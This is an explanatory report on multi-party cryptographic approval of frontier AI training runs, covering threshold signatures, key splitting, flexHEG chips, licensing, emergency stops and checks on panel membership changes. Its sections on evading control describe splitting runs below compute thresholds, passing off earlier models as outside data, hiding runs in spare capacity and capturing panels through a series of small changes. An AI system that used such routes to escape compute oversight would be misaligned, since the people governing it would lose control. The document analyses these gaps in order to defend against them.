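Suppose a run needs signatures from any ten of fifteen signatories. Each signatory keeps a private key, which is a secret number, and publishes a matching public key. The developer writes the terms of the run, including the code, the chips, the maximum number of operations and an end date, in one file. A standard function turns the file into a short string called a hash, which changes if anyone alters a single character of the file. A signatory approves the run by combining the hash with their private key to produce a signature. Anyone can then use the public key to check that the signatory signed that exact file.

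The computer that controls the chips holds the fifteen public keys. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, write out the checking program. It calculates the hash, ignores signers who are not on the list or have already been counted, tests each remaining signature, and accepts the file at the tenth valid one. It would also accept a file signed by a thief with ten real keys. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tested a similar program with three signatories. That program rejected all 1,000 attempts in each of two tests with too few signatures, and it caught attempts to count one key twice.

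Some schemes, such as FROST, combine the signatures into one short signature, but the signatories then have to generate their keys and sign through a joint procedure. *Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces* (2026) requires approval from a robot's manufacturer, its customer and a regulator, and keeps their signatures in a plain list instead. Three signatures take up 1,200 bytes, compared with 457 for one, and take about two and a half times as long to check. The extra size and time wouldn't matter to a panel that approves a few runs a year, and a list also shows the public who signed.

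The same program can enforce a nested rule by first counting signatures within each institution. It can enforce a rule with listed groups by checking whether the signers include everyone in at least one group. But whoever controls the computer running the program may be able to replace it.

### Splitting a key among the signatories

Secret sharing removes the need for the checking program. The panel encrypts something the run needs, such as the starting weights, and splits the decryption key so that only an approving coalition can rebuild the key.

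In the cryptographer Adi Shamir's method, when the quota is two, the secret is the number at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis. Each signatory gets one point on the line. Any two points determine the line and therefore the secret, but a single point is compatible with every possible secret. (Real systems use remainders after division by a large prime, so that a point doesn't hint at the secret's size.) A quota of three uses a parabola, and a quota of t uses a curve that takes t points to determine.

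For a nested rule, the panel splits the key twice. For example, if approval requires two of three signatories in at least four of five institutions, the panel first splits the key into five shares, one for each institution, so that any four can rebuild it. It then splits each share among that institution's three signatories so that any two can recover it.

The panel can split the key separately for each listed group. On the panel of seven where seats 1, 2 and 4 form a listed group, two of those seats get random numbers and the third gets the number that makes the three add up to the key. The panel repeats this with new random numbers for the other six groups. Every seat belongs to three groups, so each signatory holds three shares.

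This method becomes impractical on larger panels with a majority fallback. On the panel of 25 in rows and columns, each person needs only nine shares to cover the 25 listed groups. But the fallback also lets any thirteen members approve. There are more than five million such groups, and each would need its own set of shares. For such rules, it is better to check a list of signatures.

Neither method can count refusals by itself. A developer can leave signed refusals out of the list, and a key share can't represent a refusal because adding a share never makes the key harder to rebuild. If a panel requires five more approvals than refusals, somebody has to collect all the votes and certify the total, and that person becomes a target for bribery.

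A rebuilt key is also a danger because the developer could keep and reuse it. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a service whose key holders release their shares only to a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that can prove which software it is running. The enclave rebuilds the key in temporary memory, uses it and erases it. An approval panel would need a similar arrangement or a new key for each run.

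### Chips that accept only signed rules

Aarne and Petrie propose chips with the check built in, called flexHEG (short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees). A casing designed to reveal or resist tampering surrounds each chip and the processor that monitors it. The agreed rules might, for example, forbid training a model above a certain size unless it has passed safety tests.

All the approvers, probably major states or blocs, must sign any change to the rules. Each set of rules lasts for a period such as three months. The chip then locks unless new rules have arrived or a majority has extended the current ones, so an approver's silence never counts as approval.

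Requiring every state's signature has opposite effects depending on what the states are signing. In flexHEG they sign changes to the rules, so a new restriction needs every state's agreement, and the state most tolerant of risk decides how strict the rules can be. A larger group is likely to include an even more tolerant state. If the same states had to approve each training run unanimously, the most cautious one would decide whether it went ahead.

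If expiring rules couldn't be extended, any approver could also demand concessions from the others by refusing to sign new rules and letting everyone's chips lock. An approver that had secretly freed its own chips would have the most to gain. Letting a single approver extend the rules would remove this threat but make secret extensions easy, so requiring a majority is a compromise. Aarne and Petrie also consider accepting the veto, on the grounds that AI development affects everyone and should need the consent of all the major parties.

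The alternative is a k-of-n vote, which is the same as a t-of-n quota. It prevents one state from holding up the rest, but lets the others combine against it. To block a change alone, a state needs n − k + 1 votes, which is six under a ten-of-fifteen rule. Aarne and Petrie give the number as n − k, which is one too few.

Under either system, members might secretly sign two conflicting sets of rules. Requiring larger overlaps between coalitions, or using signing devices that number every signature, would help prevent this. Chips could also prove which version they are running and block a return to an older one. A state could still claim that some of its chips were lost in transit and run them in a secret data center. Petrie and Aarne therefore propose that chips stop working unless they regularly receive a license specifying the oldest version still allowed. CNAS (2024), a Washington think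 tank, had already suggested renewable chip licenses to enforce export controls. Under flexHEG, a quota of signatories could issue the licenses.

### No prototype for training runs

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026) graded twenty such mechanisms by how close they were to use. Multiparty cryptographic control of training runs got the lowest grade, "speculative", because nobody had built a prototype. Ansari lists four open questions: how to manage the keys, what to do when a signatory does not respond, how to choose the signatories, and how much delay the signing would add. The delay would hardly matter for a run that takes months. A panel that used no cryptography would still have to decide how to choose its members and what to do when one of them does not respond.

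No prototype for training runs appears to have followed by December 2026. The closest working system is the one AVERI used to test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, described in *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026). Both parties had to approve the code, so the enclave in effect enforced a two-of-two quota. An earlier trial with Anthropic and the UK institute used only public material, including the old model GPT-2, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

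The test ran on one graphics chip, while a frontier training run uses thousands. Some of Google's code was proprietary, and AVERI accepted that it could not inspect all of it. A Google service also checked the enclave's proof of what it was running, so AVERI still had to trust Google to some extent. Trask and colleagues report that legal agreements and code review delayed the work more than the computing did, so fifteen institutions would probably need longer than two.

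New hardware would also spread slowly. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with the monitoring processor built in would displace other chips in frontier development 3.7 to 7.9 years after the manufacturer starts work. Parts added to existing chips could arrive sooner but would be easier to remove.

For now, a panel would have to rely on law or contract and use digital signatures to record who approved what. Cloud companies could help enforce its decisions by checking the signatures before they allocate chips. Ansari notes that these companies already routinely suspend customers and restrict access. The checks would not stop developers who own their data centers or can rent chips in another country.

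### Absences, deadlines and emergency stops

Absences cause delays and also reduce the number of members needed to block a run. If a ten-of-fifteen panel has three empty seats, three of the remaining twelve members can block a run, whereas a full panel would require six. Lowering the quota to match attendance would solve this, but it would give a developer a reason to keep skeptical members away. It is safer for each institution to name deputies in advance. A deputy can have a separate key, provided the checking program counts both keys as one seat.

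Developers will reasonably want a deadline for decisions. If the panel misses it, the run should remain refused. If silence counted as approval after thirty days, a ten-of-fifteen rule would let a run start unless six members objected in time, and a developer could take advantage of this by filing several long applications just before a holiday. A cluster of decisions just before the deadline is a warning sign that members are not reading the files. When a deadline passes, the panel can call in the deputies and publish the names of members who have not voted.

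Emergencies need a faster way to stop a run than letting its permission expire. If permissions last three months, members who refuse to renew one may have to wait nearly that long for the run to stop. Shorter permissions reduce the wait but make more work for everyone. Mithril Security's *Technical collaboration with the Future of Life Institute* demonstrates an immediate stop for a model in use. The server must get approval from a custodian's computer before answering each request, so the custodian can stop the model by shutting that computer down. But there is only one custodian, so a power cut there would also stop the model.

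An approval panel could let any three members pause a run for a few days. The run would then resume only with ten new signatures. To prevent harassment, the same three members should need new evidence to pause it again. Some licensing schemes are designed to make a stop very hard. Aarne and Petrie mention a license that is valid with any one major state's signature, so all major states must agree before anyone's chips stop. That protects users against political abuse but would be useless in an emergency. They also suggest separating research chips from those that run critical services, which would let a panel stop a training run without shutting down the services.

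### Runs that stay below the threshold

If developers need the panel's approval only above 10^26 operations, they can train to just below that number, save the model and start a "new" run from it. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each monitoring processor keep a record of all the computation that could have contributed to its data, and attach the record to anything it sends to another chip. The records list each source separately, so computation is counted only once even if its results pass back and forth between chips.

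A developer could still bring in an earlier model disguised as outside data. An auditor could vouch for such data, or the chips could make it wait. With a wait of three months, reaching 10^27 operations in ten runs of 10^26 would take at least 27 months, because there are nine waits between ten runs. (Petrie and Aarne count ten and get 30.)

Counting operations leaves some loopholes open. Ansari lists four that Pistillo and Villalobos identified. A developer can fine-tune an existing model with a small run, transfer abilities from a larger model to a new one, enlarge a model after its initial training, or use more computation when running the model. The panel can reduce the first three by adding up the computation used for a model and its predecessors. The fourth involves no extra training, so the panel would catch it only by voting on internal use or release.

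Developers may also hide runs altogether. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports that a program could tell training from other work by the electric current a chip draws, with 97 percent accuracy on kinds of models it had not seen. An operator might try to defeat such a check by training a model on capacity left spare while declared work runs.

Cankaya doubts that totals are enough to catch a determined state, and proposes recording a hash of all the work that passes through a data center's network. Inspectors could later demand the full records for a random sample. If they checked 1 percent of the records and a secret run had left 500, the chance of missing all 500 would be less than 1 percent. They would still need physical inspections to check that nobody had bypassed the recorders.

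### Approvals that outlive the facts

After signatories approve a training run, the developer may change the training data, or tests of a checkpoint may reveal abilities that nobody forecast. If the signatures cover a hash of the plan, they will no longer match if the plan changes. New test results don't change the hash, so each permission should also expire at a set date, number of operations or checkpoint, whichever comes first. The panel can specify in advance which results would end it sooner.

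Renewal should normally take as many signatures as the original approval. FlexHEG makes extension easier than change because a lapse would lock everybody's chips. Stopping a single training run does less damage than that. If eight signatures could renew a permission that had required ten, the run could continue after losing the support it needed to start.

### Replacing members

Petrie and Aarne point out that an update can change who approves later updates and how many signatures those updates need. The procedure for changing the panel is therefore part of the approval rule. If a run needs ten of fifteen signatures but eight votes are enough to replace a member, eight members can replace the other seven with allies and then approve any run they like.

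Smaller steps can have the same result. Suppose five institutions have three votes each, ten votes approve a run, and the rules allow any change that moves a single vote. Two institutions start with six votes between them, and after four permitted changes they have ten and can approve a run without the other three.

Jo (2026), in *Sequence-Level Security for Active Weighted Signature Reconfiguration*, proves that this is a general weakness of signature schemes whose members, weights and thresholds can change while they are in use. Choi, Jang and colleagues (2026) had designed such a scheme for blockchains that weight members' votes by how much money they have deposited. Jo shows that a series of changes, each valid on its own, can give authority to a group that did not have it at the start. Jo proposes checking the effect of the whole series, including old key material, before allowing the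 next change. In tests, this check rejected unsafe series and took only microseconds.

Members can keep their key shares after they leave a panel. Suppose a panel splits a key into fifteen shares, any ten of which can rebuild it, and gives each new member another share of the same key. Once ten members have left, they can rebuild the key without any current member. The panel should therefore replace the key itself whenever someone leaves and make the chips reject the old one. It should also require at least as many votes to change the membership as to approve a run, and recalculate the smallest group that can approve a run before each membership change takes effect.

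### A checklist for a published approval rule

1. Identify the decision that a signature permits (training, continuing past a checkpoint, internal use or release) and the document it covers.
2. Work out what happens if nobody responds. The run should not start.
3. Find the smallest group of people who can approve a run and the smallest who can block one. Then count the institutions in each.
4. Look for two approving coalitions with no member in common, and for permissions or orders that could conflict.
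5. List the signatories who share an employer, a funder, an appointing authority or a source of evidence. See whether any such set can approve alone.
6. Ask for estimates of how often the panel would approve an unsafe run and refuse a safe one, and recalculate them on the assumption that the signatories' errors are related.
7. Find out who checks the signatures, and what would physically or legally stop a developer who had too few.
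8. Check when permissions expire, how many signatures renew them, and who can stop a run in the meantime.
9. Try to avoid the threshold by splitting a run, starting from an existing model or moving to another country.
10. Count the votes needed to change the members, their weights, the quota or the keys. If that number is below the quota, treat it as the real quota.
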